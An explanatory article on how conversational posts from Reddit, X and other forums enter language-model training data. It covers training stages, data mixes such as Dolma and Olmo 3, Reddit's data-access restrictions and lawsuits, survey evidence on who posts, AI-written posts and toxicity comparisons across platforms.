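# What a language model inherits when most of its conversational data comes from one social platform

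## How one platform's conversations get into a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers build these models from very large collections of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, and posts from sites where people talk to one another. These posts are a small part of the collections that developers have described in recent years, but they contain many of the examples of people thanking, correcting and insulting each other. They also tend to come from a few sites. The main English source has been Reddit, an American discussion site whose users gather in topic communities, called subreddits, and vote each other's posts up or down. Chinese developers have used Weibo and Douban, and the company behind the chatbot Grok has the posts from X, formerly Twitter.

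A model whose examples of conversation come mostly from one social platform could learn how the platform's users phrase things, how readily they quarrel and which politics they take for granted, along with the information they post. Whether it does depends first on how its developers obtain the posts, how many they include, how they divide them into documents and at which stage of training they use them.

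### The stages of training

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models, is a well-documented early example. Google pretrained the models on 1.56 trillion words, which took about 58 days on 1,024 chips (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022).

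Throughout this stage an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce a quantity, the loss. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to x_T it is

loss = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A good guess adds little to the sum and a confident wrong guess adds a lot.

Suppose that on some forum, after a user writes "thanks, that fixed it", 70% of the replies begin with "No" (as in "no problem") and 30% with "Glad". A model that predicts exactly 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 on that token. A model that predicts 90% for the more common opening and 10% for the other has a higher average loss, 0.76, because its loss is large each time "Glad" appears. The loss is lowest when the predicted percentages equal the frequencies in the text. The formula doesn't measure courtesy or truth, so a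 model with a low loss has to reproduce the habits of its text, good and bad, in about the proportions in which they occur. The same model can learn one set of frequencies for contracts and another for gaming forums, and the opening words of a prompt largely determine which set applies.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or four more questions, as a page of forum posts would. The later stages that turn a base model into an assistant are called post-training. For LaMDA, one part of post-training used 6,400 dialogues that paid workers held with the model. Other workers judged whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting, and Google trained the model further on their judgements. Current practice has more steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training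 on example answers, then on preferences between better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and is adjusted according to their scores.

Training the base model took more than 90% of the computing that went into Olmo 3. Because pretraining takes so much computing, hardly anyone pretrains a large model twice, with and without a platform's posts, to see the difference. Researchers instead use continued pretraining, in which they take a finished model, continue next-token prediction on text they choose, and look at what has changed. Careful studies also train a second copy of the model on the same amount of other text, since any further training changes a model somewhat.

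### What counts as conversation

Here, conversational data means training text in which people address or answer one another, such as posts, replies and forum threads. A model could learn several things from it, and they need separate names.

Register is the variety of language that fits a situation. Chat, news reports and legal text differ in grammar and word choice even when they cover the same event. Interpersonal stance is whether a reply agrees with, disagrees with or stays neutral toward what another speaker said. Policy stance is support for or opposition to a political proposal. The two kinds of stance are easy to confuse. Suppose someone posts that the city should close its centre to cars. One reader replies that this is exactly right, and another replies that the idea is feeble and the city should close every street to cars. Both readers favour restricting cars, so they share a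 policy stance, but only the first agrees with the poster. A model might learn from a combative site to contradict people without learning the site's politics, or the other way round.

### From half the tokens to three percent

Models built purely to chat relied most on a single platform. In 2019, Microsoft trained DialoGPT on 147 million conversations extracted from Reddit threads. In 2020, Facebook pretrained BlenderBot on about 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on a much smaller amount of purpose-made dialogue. Chinese dialogue models of the same period relied on Weibo, a microblogging service, and Douban, a site where people discuss books and films. Developers used Reddit largely because its posts were public and already arranged as replies, and because they could download years of them in bulk from an archive called Pushshift.

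Google's 2022 models mixed conversation with other text. Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA on 1.12 billion dialogues and nearly three billion other documents so that it could also serve as a general language model. They note that earlier dialogue models had trained on dialogue alone. Dialogue from public forums still made up half of LaMDA's mix. PaLM, which Google released the same year, was built as a general-purpose model, and half of its training tokens came from social media conversations. These two models have the largest known volumes of conversation, but Google described the sources only by type, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from any one platform.

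The share was far lower in a large English collection whose makers published both the text and the method for building it. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,059 billion tokens, of which 81% are from web pages and 89 billion, or 2.9%, are from Reddit posts. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first model family that the Allen Institute trained on this collection, gives a figure of 80 billion tokens for Reddit. Reddit was the only source labeled "social media".

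A figure of 3% sounds negligible, and for chemistry or spelling it probably is. For conversation it may not be. Take an invented corpus of one trillion tokens in which 3% of the text is conversation and 80% of that conversation comes from one platform:

| Part of the corpus | Tokens | Share of all tokens | Share of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation from the one platform | 24 billion | 2.4% | 80% |
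| Conversation from everywhere else | 6 billion | 0.6% | 20% |
| All other text | 970 billion | 97% | none |

The platform supplies 2.4% of the tokens and 80% of the examples of people answering each other. A model learns which words are likely in each context, so the 80% figure is the one that matters when it predicts a reply to a remark. An encyclopedia article on enzymes gives little help in predicting how someone responds to an insult. If a fraction c of a corpus is conversation and a fraction p of that conversation comes from one platform, the platform's share of the corpus is c × p. If a developer publishes only this share, as a line in a table of sources, readers have to guess p.

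The arithmetic is simplified. A platform that supplies 80% of the tokens supplies 80% of the exchanges only if its exchanges are as long, on average, as those elsewhere. Novels, interviews and film scripts also contain dialogue, though few would count a novelist's dialogue as people answering each other. Post-training also adds a small number of conversations, but at a stage when they strongly affect how the model behaves.

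### What Olmo 3 discloses

Olmo 3 is among the most fully documented recent models, and its main pretraining mix has no separate category for social media. *Olmo 3* lists 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1% web pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% code, 2.6% mathematical web pages, and under 1% other papers and encyclopedias. The web portion may include forum pages, but the developers sorted web pages by topic, not format, so their tables don't show how much of the mix is conversation.

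The developers' method for setting the proportions probably did not increase the share of conversation. They trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, scored them on benchmarks and calculated which mixture should do best. The benchmarks covered mathematics, code and question answering, so they gave the developers no particular reason to keep small talk or argument. The winning mixture sharply raised the amount of text about science and software.

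Reddit data appears again in the stage after the main run, which the developers call midtraining. In this stage they trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Of these, 5.9 billion come from "Reddit To Flashcards", the largest of the mix's three question-and-answer sources. To build it, the developers picked academically relevant subreddits, paired submissions with comments on them, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite each pair as multiple-choice questions in one of seven formats.

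A small controlled experiment in continued pretraining tested whether the flashcards helped. One copy of a partly trained model received 5 billion tokens of flashcards and 5 billion of web text, and another received 10 billion of web text. The first did over 2 points better on multiple-choice questions outside science and mathematics, and 3 points better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. This is decent evidence that Reddit threads contain useful knowledge. The experiment didn't measure whether the model picks up Reddit's manners, and rewriting the threads as multiple-choice questions presumably removes most of them. The questions keep the subject people were discussing, but the phrasing is GPT-4o mini's and there is no record of who agreed with whom. The flashcards make up about a tenth of one percent of the tokens Olmo 3 was trained on before post-training.

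The midtraining pool for Olmo 3's predecessor included 1.26 billion tokens of curated questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Within about two years, the same institute went from using about 80 billion tokens of Reddit posts to a much smaller amount of Stack Exchange data, and then to machine-made paraphrases of Reddit content. Much of the data labeled as dialogue in Olmo 3's midtraining is also synthetic, including a set of generated conversations about mathematics problems. One institute's choices are weak evidence about the industry, but they show that a developer can use the knowledge on a platform without including most of its conversation.

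Much less is known about most other models. Soldaini and colleagues complained in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, in some cases not even its size. The makers of leading downloadable models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, published the trained parameters but not the training text. *Olmo 3* still uses this difference to separate "fully open" models from "open-weight" ones, and puts Qwen, Gemma and Llama in the second group. For a closed model, outsiders have to infer p from licences, lawsuits and the model's behaviour.

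### Turning a thread into a document

A developer who includes a platform's posts word for word still has to decide what counts as one document. A Reddit thread is a tree in which users comment on a submission and on each other's comments. A language model processes text as a single sequence of tokens, so someone has to flatten the tree.

Dolma's builders tested three ways of doing this on the 378 million posts that they had obtained through Pushshift, which ran from December 2005 to March 2023:

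- every submission and every comment as a document of its own
- comments from the same thread joined into a dialogue of several turns, with submissions kept separate
- the submission and all the comments below it in one long document

Dolma's builders trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each layout for at most 150 billion tokens and scored it on eight benchmarks. Single posts worked best, so Dolma uses them. The builders suspected that the artificial formatting needed to join posts had hurt the layouts that combined them, and left the question for later work.

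The eight benchmarks test reading, science questions and common sense. None has the model carry on a conversation, so the experiment could not have detected better conversation, the main benefit that stitched threads might offer. The builders also warn that their models were small. The results therefore don't show that threads are bad training text for a model meant for dialogue.

When a model is trained on a comment without its thread, the loss covers the probability of each word given the earlier words of that comment, but not the probability of the reply given the remark that provoked it. A model that reads "No, that's backwards" without the claim it answers can learn that people on Reddit write this way, which is register, but not when they do so. Unless the commenter quotes the other person, the comment contains no example of how to reply, so the training data loses most of the interpersonal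 stance, which is a relation between two posts.

A minimum length adds to this effect. Soldaini and colleagues dropped all comments shorter than 500 characters, roughly 80 or 90 words, and all submissions shorter than 400. This removes "thanks, that worked" and most other quick replies, and leaves the long, essay-like comments. Dolma's Reddit portion therefore contains billions of words that people wrote in conversation, but very little of the back-and-forth between them. The 80% in the invented example would be wrong for a corpus in this format, because the platform would supply most of the conversational wording but almost no examples of people answering each other.

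The chat models, by contrast, were trained on whole exchanges. DialoGPT used each path through the tree, from the submission down to a last reply, as one training text. BlenderBot learned to produce a comment from the thread that led up to it. LaMDA's dialogues average about twelve utterances each, which implies that Google also kept the exchanges together. Two models can therefore train on the same number of Reddit tokens and learn very different things about how people on Reddit treat each other, and a table of sources will not show the difference.

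### Who can get the posts now

Reddit used to be the easy choice for conversational data because anyone could get its posts for free, but that has nearly ended. The company licensed its posts to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI in May 2024, and has since worked to end free access.

On September 30, 2026, Reddit published a schedule under which it would take no new requests for its public data interface (API) after October 31, stop its RSS feeds on November 13, begin cutting off unregistered apps on January 12, 2027, and end the remaining public access in March 2027. Partners with written agreements are exempt. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, notes that in August the company had still promised to support limited public access. RSS feeds let any program fetch a page's newest posts without logging in, and Reddit says it is dropping them because of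 large-scale scraping, the automated copying of its pages. Academic researchers are among those who must now move to Reddit's own app platform or obtain an agreement. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, cites an interview in which chief executive Steve Huffman gave three reasons for the latest restrictions, of which Heer finds two believable: a better experience for users, a stronger advertising business and protection from scrapers.

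Reddit has also sued companies that it says took posts without permission. Its suit against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes five claims under California law, including breach of contract and trespass. Anthropic tried to have the case treated as a federal copyright dispute, but in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson refused and sent it back to a state court in San Francisco (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Her order did not decide whether Reddit's claims are valid, but it matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence to copyright claims and not to a claim that someone broke a site's terms.

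In a second suit, Reddit accuses the scraping company SerpApi of taking Reddit posts and selling them to the AI search company Perplexity. SerpApi allegedly took the posts from Google's search results rather than from Reddit's own pages, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss the case.

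So far, all this seems unlikely to produce many more licences. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reddit's shares fell 21% after its results for the second quarter of 2026 included no new data agreement. Advertising remains its main source of revenue. Even the arrangement with Google looked insecure that summer. In *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, Bell (2026) mentions rumours of a break and quotes Huffman's objection that people want Reddit itself, not a summary of it.

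The closures make the platform's influence harder to study. Licensed developers can train on current Reddit posts without having to disclose how much of that text they use, while the Reddit posts in Dolma, which anyone can examine, stop in March 2023.

X is the extreme case because the platform and the model have the same owner. xAI, which develops Grok, bought X in March 2025, so it needs no licence from another company to train on the posts.

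## Who writes the posts

The people whose posts end up in a training corpus are a small and unusual part of the public. Most people don't use any given discussion site, and of those who do, many only read and a few write a great deal. Some posts never reach a developer because users delete them, moderators remove them or the site blocks the collecting software.

A formula covers the first two steps, using a platform and writing on it. If group g has n_g users on the platform, and each of them writes a_g words on average, then

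group g's share of the text = (n_g × a_g) / Σ_h (n_h × a_h)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a forum has 60 members under 30, who write 100 words a month each, and 40 older members, who write 300. The younger members are 60% of the users but write 6,000 of the 18,000 words, a third of the text. To include the losses before collection, multiply each product by the fraction of the group's words that survives. If the older members delete half of what they write, the two groups end up with equal shares.

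Surveys give fairly good estimates of n. Researchers know much less about a, and hardly anything about survival. The posts rarely help, because a Reddit post shows a username but no age, sex or party. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, defended this anonymity in a June 2026 interview, arguing that people write candidly about illness and addiction because they can leave their names off.

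### Who uses Reddit and X

The best American figures come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organisation that asks about 5,000 adults each year which platforms they ever use. In the 2025 survey, 26% named Reddit and 21% named X (Gottfried and Park, 2025, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*). Reddit's users are younger and better educated than the public. About four in ten college graduates use the site, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less. Between 2023 and 2025, use of X rose from 20% to 24% among Republicans and fell from 26% to 19% among Democrats, counting independents who lean toward a party.

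A newer Pew Research Center survey, *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), reached 5,511 adults from January to June 2026. Reddit use held steady at 25%, and X use fell to 18%. The Republican lead on X shrank to one point, well within the margin of error.

| US adults who ever use the platform, 2026 | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 25% | 18% |
| Men | 27% | 23% |
| Women | 23% | 14% |
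| Ages 18–29 | 40% | 31% |
| Ages 30–49 | 35% | 20% |
| Ages 50–64 | 18% | 17% |
| Ages 65 and over | 6% | 7% |
| High school or less | 12% | 14% |
| Some college | 27% | 20% |
| College graduates | 36% | 22% |
| Republicans and leaners | 20% | 20% |
| Democrats and leaners | 32% | 19% |

"Ever use" is a loose measure because it includes people who open a Reddit link twice a year. Pew also profiles the people who regularly get news on each site, who probably more closely resemble the people in its political threads. In August 2025, 67% of regular news consumers on both X and Reddit were men, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). X's news consumers were 56% Republican and 42% Democratic, and 35% were under 30. Reddit's were 63% Democratic and 34% Republican, with 39% under 30 and only 2% aged 65 or over.

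Men make up two-thirds of the people who go to Reddit for news, but only about 54% of all Reddit users, an estimate from the 2026 figures that assumes the country has equal numbers of men and women. The surveys are a year apart, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. A developer who selects political threads therefore probably gets a higher share of male writers than one who takes the whole site. Few adults regularly get news on either X or Reddit. In August 2026, 10% did so on X, down from 15% in 2020, and 9% did so on Reddit, up from 6%, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026).

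### From visiting to posting

Frequent visitors have more chances to post, so daily use is a better guide to who writes the posts than occasional use. Gottfried and Park found that 15% of men and 6% of women used X every day in early 2025. If there are equal numbers of men and women in the population, men are about 71% of daily users. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between two-thirds and three-quarters.

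Men make up 71% of daily visitors in Pew's survey, but Pew didn't ask how much those visitors post, so the survey can't show what share of their text men write. If these men and women write the same amount on average, the men's share is also 71%. If the average man writes 50% more than the average woman, it rises to 79%, and if the average woman writes twice as much as the average man, it falls to 56%.

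Posting rates also vary far more between individuals than these examples suggest. Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, linked American adults' survey answers to their Twitter accounts and found that the most active 10% wrote 80% of the group's tweets. On average, someone in the top 10% wrote 36 times as much as someone in the rest. The top 10% were also much more likely than other users to be women, so the 71% figure may not match men's share of the text. McClain, Widjaya and colleagues (2021), in *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, found that the most active quarter wrote 97% of the tweets. Both studies describe Twitter, now X, before its change of owner. The company ended free access to its data in 2023, which has made it much harder for outsiders to repeat the measurements.

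During pretraining, each token counts equally, no matter who wrote it. If one user posts 36 times as often as another and their posts are equally long, that user has 36 times the weight. A model therefore largely picks up the habits of a platform's heaviest posters, while most members may write quite differently or not at all.

People also talk in places that no corpus includes. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56% of adults had chatted about news or shared it privately in the past week, 45% had liked or saved posts about news, and only 26% had posted, shared or commented publicly (Shearer, 2026, *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?*). Developers can collect the public posts, so a model's training data contains a lot of people arguing in front of an audience and very little of how the same people discuss the news with a friend.

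*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) applies the formula to politics on X and Facebook. The data come from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that asked thousands of citizens in 2020 and 2024 how often they visited each platform, how often they posted about politics there, and whom they had voted for. Törnberg scored the answers about posting from 20 for several times a day down to 0 for never.

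In 2020, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points in political posting on Twitter (now X). By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead, even though users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Democrats had kept visiting but posted far less. Inferring the political lean of 2024 posts from a survey of users would therefore have given the wrong direction.

The scores are crude and understate the weight of the most active accounts, because someone who posts a hundred times a day gets the same 20 as someone who posts three times. Only about a fifth of American adults use X, and fewer post about politics there, so the estimates probably rest on a few hundred people in each year. Still, a swing of about 50 points is too large to attribute to chance, and the same method found only a modest Republican shift on Facebook.

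Törnberg also compared posting with partisanship, measured as the gap between respondents' 0-to-100 ratings of the two parties. On both platforms those with the widest gaps posted most, and on X people with mixed feelings posted least. Political posting fell overall between 2020 and 2024, but its link with partisanship grew stronger, particularly on X. Committed partisans therefore make up a far larger share of a corpus of political posts than of users, let alone voters, though this doesn't establish whether a model trained on the corpus picks up their politics.

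### What survives until collection

Figures on lost posts are scarce, but how a developer gets the text suggests which posts are missing. Pushshift, the archive behind Dolma's Reddit data, copied posts soon after users wrote them. A crawler that visits a year later finds only what users and moderators have left up, so its copy will contain less from people who often delete their comments and less of what moderators remove, which is presumably ruder than average.

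Access rules also determine which years of Reddit posts a developer can obtain. Reddit began charging for its data interface in June 2023. In July 2024 it changed the file that lists what crawlers may copy, and Google became the only search engine able to index recent posts, PPC Land reports. A developer with no licence may therefore have plenty of old Reddit text but little recent text.

The developer's own filters remove more text, and they affect some writers more than others. Dolma excludes every comment under 500 characters, so a user who writes only one-line jokes contributes nothing, however many they write. If graduates write longer comments than other users, the rule would increase their share of the data, and they are already overrepresented on the site.

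### Why the date of the archive matters

Both platforms' users have changed, though the platforms' role in public life has stayed much the same. In Pew's surveys, 11% of American adults said they used Reddit in 2019, 18% in 2021 and 26% in 2025. Pew switched from telephone interviews to mainly web and paper questionnaires during that time, which may explain part of the rise. Huffman describes the site's early users as "basically all 20some dudes" and partly blames an interface so poor that few people except gamers would tolerate it. Dolma's Reddit data stops in March 2023, so it includes posts by those early users but none by people who joined after that date.

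About a third of American adults have left an online community, most often because they lost interest, and younger adults are more likely to have left one (Gottfried, 2026, *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*). A platform can therefore report the same number of users two years in a row even though different people are writing the posts.

Dates matter even more for X, which was still Twitter when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use it in 2023, Republicans were more likely to in 2025, and the two were about equally likely to in 2026. According to Törnberg's figures, political posts from 2020 and 2024 come from populations with opposite partisan leanings. A developer who pooled equal amounts from those two years would get a Democratic lead of about 20 points, which matches neither year.

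A model trained on the mixture could learn the platform of 2020 and the platform of 2024 as separate contexts instead of averaging them, because posts mention candidates and events that strongly suggest when they were written. It would fall back on the mixture when a prompt contains no clue to the date. Anyone trying to predict the result needs to know which years the posts came from and how much text came from each, as well as the platform.

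### People whom the surveys leave out

Pew surveys adults in the United States, and the election studies cover only US citizens. Neither source includes teenagers under 18, who also post. They also miss most of Twitter's users, who lived outside the United States. In its last quarterly report as a public company, for spring 2022, Twitter counted 237.8 million daily users, of whom 41.5 million, about one in six, were American. Reddit had 127 million daily users in early 2026, and even earlier, about half of its visitors came from outside the United States.

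Keeping only English text removes most of the posts from Japan or Brazil but keeps those that people in Britain, India or Nigeria write in English. These writers don't fit on a scale from Democrat to Republican, and they may disagree with both American parties about what counts as a moderate position on issues such as guns or public health care. The American profiles are therefore a reasonable guide to who writes in threads about American politics, but a weaker guide to who writes the platform's English text as a whole.

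Smaller forums are harder to describe. Pew asks about roughly a dozen large platforms, and a general survey would reach too few users of small ones to describe them well. If 0.5% of adults use a forum, a sample of 5,000 contains about 25 of them, and a percentage based on 25 people has a margin of error of at least 20 points. Stack Exchange, hobby boards and most subreddits have this problem. For example, Olmo 3's developers chose the subreddits behind its flashcards for their academic content, so the members are probably more educated than Reddit's users in general, but no survey confirms it. A developer who adds many small forums to depend less on Reddit gets a wider range of people, but researchers have measured Reddit's population and not the populations of those forums.

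### Posts written by AI

The formula credits each post to the person who put it online, which was a safe assumption until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to PPC Land's account of the June 2026 interview, Huffman said the most common AI-written material on Reddit comes from "a normal user who uses AI to write a post" and then pastes it in, rather than from bots. Reddit allows this. Huffman said the company can't ban it, because people are going to write that way, and that he relies on readers to recognise such posts and vote them down.

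Huffman gave no figure for how common they are. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran a detector over posts from three platforms and compared January 2022 with October 2024:

| Posts that the detector classed as AI-written | January 2022 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (a blogging site) | 1.8% | 37.0% |
| Quora (a question-and-answer site) | 2.1% | 39.0% |
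| Reddit | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Since ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, the first column probably consists mostly of false alarms. Subtracting it leaves an increase of about one percentage point for Reddit and more than 35 points for each of the other two. Detector errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between platforms. The levels are less certain, because detectors can miss text that a person has edited. The figures are also two years old. Chatbots have improved greatly since then and far more people use them, so Reddit's share today could be much higher.

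Reddit acts against automated accounts. The company said in June 2026 that it blocks up to 23 million views of spam a day, and Huffman wants to use phones and passkeys to verify that a human is behind each account without learning who it is. Such a check would stop some bots, but a verified human could still paste in a chatbot's answer, and readers can't always tell whether a human wrote what they are reading. Bonnett (2026), in *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*, guesses that people use Reddit partly to find advice from humans instead of AI.

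Training on chatbot-written posts is likely to affect a model's register more than its stance. A user who asks a chatbot for an angry reply to a landlord's post has still chosen which side to take, even though the chatbot writes the wording. Newer archives may therefore keep much of the users' opinions while the wording drifts toward that of existing assistants.

Dolma's Reddit posts end four months after ChatGPT appeared, so they contain very little text generated by language models. A developer who licenses current posts gets writing from the people who use the site today, along with an unknown amount of text from other companies' models.

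## How people talk on Reddit, X and forums

The same person may write three careful paragraphs on a plumbing subreddit and post a one-line jeer on X an hour later. The style of a platform's text therefore depends on the site's design, its moderators, its members' habits and the subject of the thread, as well as on who the users are.

### How design shapes a reply

An ordinary X account is limited to 280 characters per post, which leaves room to contradict someone but little room to explain why. A Reddit comment can run to 10,000. Replying is also more optional than in speech. *Microblog Analysis as a Programme of Work* (2015) compares Twitter with face-to-face conversation, where a gap disrupts the exchange. On Twitter nobody has to respond at once, and many people never respond when called to account. Several users may also reply to the same tweet without taking notice of each other. Training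 on such threads therefore gives a model many examples of challenges but fewer of how people answer them.

Reddit and X arrange replies as a tree. Many older forums show a single chronological list, so members copy the passage they are answering into their post, which keeps the remark and the reply together even when a training example contains only one post. A quote post on X instead shows another user's post to the quoter's followers with a comment attached, so the writer is often talking about that user rather than to them.

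There is little evidence that quoting encourages contempt. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) found that quotes made up 7% of English posts containing hate speech and 3% of ordinary posts. But more than half of the ordinary posts were reposts, which contain no new writing. Without reposts, quotes make up about 9% of the hateful posts and 7% of the ordinary ones, and the hateful posts are less likely to be replies (46% compared with 62%).

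On Reddit and Stack Exchange, users' votes affect how prominently a post appears. On X, an algorithm chooses much of what each user sees. *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports research that found the algorithm favours posts written to make people angry.

Lists of trending topics also draw people to the same arguments. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, 2026) used a language model to classify 17.7 million tweets from German trending topics between April 2021 and July 2023. It separated criticism, which objects to what opponents do or propose, from antagonizing rhetoric, which treats them as enemies or belittles them. About a third of the tweets were antagonizing, a higher share than in a random sample of German tweets. The most active sharers within each political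 camp retweeted critical and antagonizing tweets up to twice as often as tweets with neither.

The boundary between the two is blurry. The researchers disagreed with each other about 256 of the 1,000 tweets they labelled by hand. Quarrels may also make topics trend, so the comparison doesn't show that trending lists make people hostile. Either way, a developer who collects posts from trending topics gets a harsher sample of the platform than one who collects at random.

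### What moderators remove

Every community has discourse norms, the written or unwritten rules for how its members should speak. Reddit has a sitewide policy, and volunteer moderators add rules for their own subreddits, but about half of subreddits have no written rules. Newcomers learn the unwritten ones from votes, replies and removals.

*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 large subreddits. From May 2016 to March 2017, the researchers saved Reddit comments as users posted them and looked each one up again a day later. By then Reddit had replaced the text of any comment that a moderator had taken down. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's removals, then ran all 100 on every comment to estimate which other subreddits would have removed it too. They grouped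 the subreddits that tended to agree and read samples of the comments to work out what was wrong with them.

Eight norms held almost everywhere on Reddit. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes how the researchers found them by looking for comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would have removed. Seven of the norms prohibited misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic abuse, personal attacks, links to pornography, attacks on Reddit, abuse or criticism of moderators, and comments that called another user too sensitive. The eighth concerned Donald Trump, and the views it prohibited varied by subreddit. The data cover the 2016 election, so that norm may have faded.

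Other norms applied only in certain groups of subreddits. Moderators in some groups removed personal anecdotes, mockery of religion or hostility toward immigrants, while those in others let them stand. Some removed comments that only thanked someone or acknowledged a good point. A few norms were unique to one subreddit. Moderators of r/AskScience, for instance, removed attempts to explain new discoveries with high-school science.

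Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, also discourages thanks. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020) separates general offences in the site's comments, such as rudeness, from offences specific to the site, such as pleasantries and remarks that are no longer needed. The site is meant to be a library of answers, and a page of thank-yous makes an answer harder to find.

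These rules affect what a model learns about manners. Even an archive that saved comments before moderators removed them will lack the thanks that regular members have learned not to write, so the text may look curt even where nobody was unfriendly. Disagreement can also be polite in some communities. On r/ChangeMyView, direct replies are supposed to challenge the poster's opinion, so a model trained mainly on that subreddit would learn to treat contradiction as the normal way to respond.

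The classifiers predict what moderators would have done, based on wording alone. Removed comments also show what moderators forbid, not what members usually write. Researchers who count bad behaviour across Reddit have to choose between shared and local standards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) counts only violations of widely shared norms on 97 popular subreddits, so it leaves out comments that broke only a local rule. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) uses a broader scheme, based on 24 types of subreddit rule, that covers violations ranging from bad formatting to trolling.

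Strict rules don't necessarily make a community quieter. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) found that users interacted more with each other in subreddits that put greater emphasis on restricting content, though this may be because busy communities need more rules.

### How one reply affects the next

Twitter had no volunteer moderators, so its users had to deal with rudeness themselves. Aleksandric, Singhal and colleagues studied how they did this in *The Power of Social Norms* (2022), and later extended the study with data from 2023. They collected about 137,000 conversations, each consisting of a random English tweet and all its replies from the first 48 hours. A classifier labeled 2.4% of the tweets toxic.

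The researchers then examined 9,107 conversations with a toxic reply. If the first response to it was also toxic, fewer users later posted non-toxic replies and the rest of the conversation tended to be more toxic. When more people had already joined the conversation, fewer responded civilly to the toxic reply. Only 19.7% of the responses the researchers read closely tried to defend the target or calm things down.

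The study controlled for topic and account features, which rules out some other explanations, but it couldn't randomly assign the first response. A very provocative remark might produce both a toxic first response and a toxic conversation, without one causing the other. The cause matters less for a model than for a moderator, because next-token training picks up the pattern that insults follow insults either way.

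In civil exchanges, too, replies tend to resemble the posts they answer. *TACO* (2024) sorts tweets by whether they contain an inference, information, both or neither. When a tweet gave a reasoned argument, 51% of the replies did too. When it only passed on information, 26% of the replies gave a reasoned argument and 57% only passed on information. Documents that contain a single post, like Dolma's, mostly lose this pattern.

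### Toxicity on eight platforms

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of platforms. It applies the same toxicity classifier to about 500 million comments posted on eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest comments are from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. A comment counted as toxic if it scored above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

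| Platform | Years covered | Least toxic topic | Most toxic topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1% (science) | 9% (news) |
| Twitter | 2010–January 2023 | 7% (climate change, news) | 8% (vaccines) |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4% (vaccines) | 6% (Brexit, news) |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4% (vaccines) | 7% (news) |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2% (news) | 12% (conspiracy theories) |
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5% (conspiracy theories) | 9% (news) |
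| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% (whole feed) | 13% (whole feed) |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10% (conspiracy theories) | 19% (news, politics) |

On the three topics that Reddit and Twitter share, the rates are 7% on both platforms for climate change, 9% on Reddit and 7% on Twitter for news, and 4% on Reddit and 8% on Twitter for vaccines. The largest gap between the platforms is four percentage points, half the gap between science and news within Reddit. A developer who wants civil text would therefore gain more by choosing the right subreddits than by choosing Reddit over Twitter. The academic subreddits that the Olmo 3 developers picked are probably near the civil end.

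Each Reddit "topic" is a single community, which complicates the comparison. The science comments all come from r/science and the vaccine comments from r/VaccineDebate, a forum with only about 5,000 commenters in the data. The low rate for science could reflect the subject, the people it attracts or the moderators. The dates also differ, since the Reddit news comments are all from 2018 and the Twitter ones begin in 2020.

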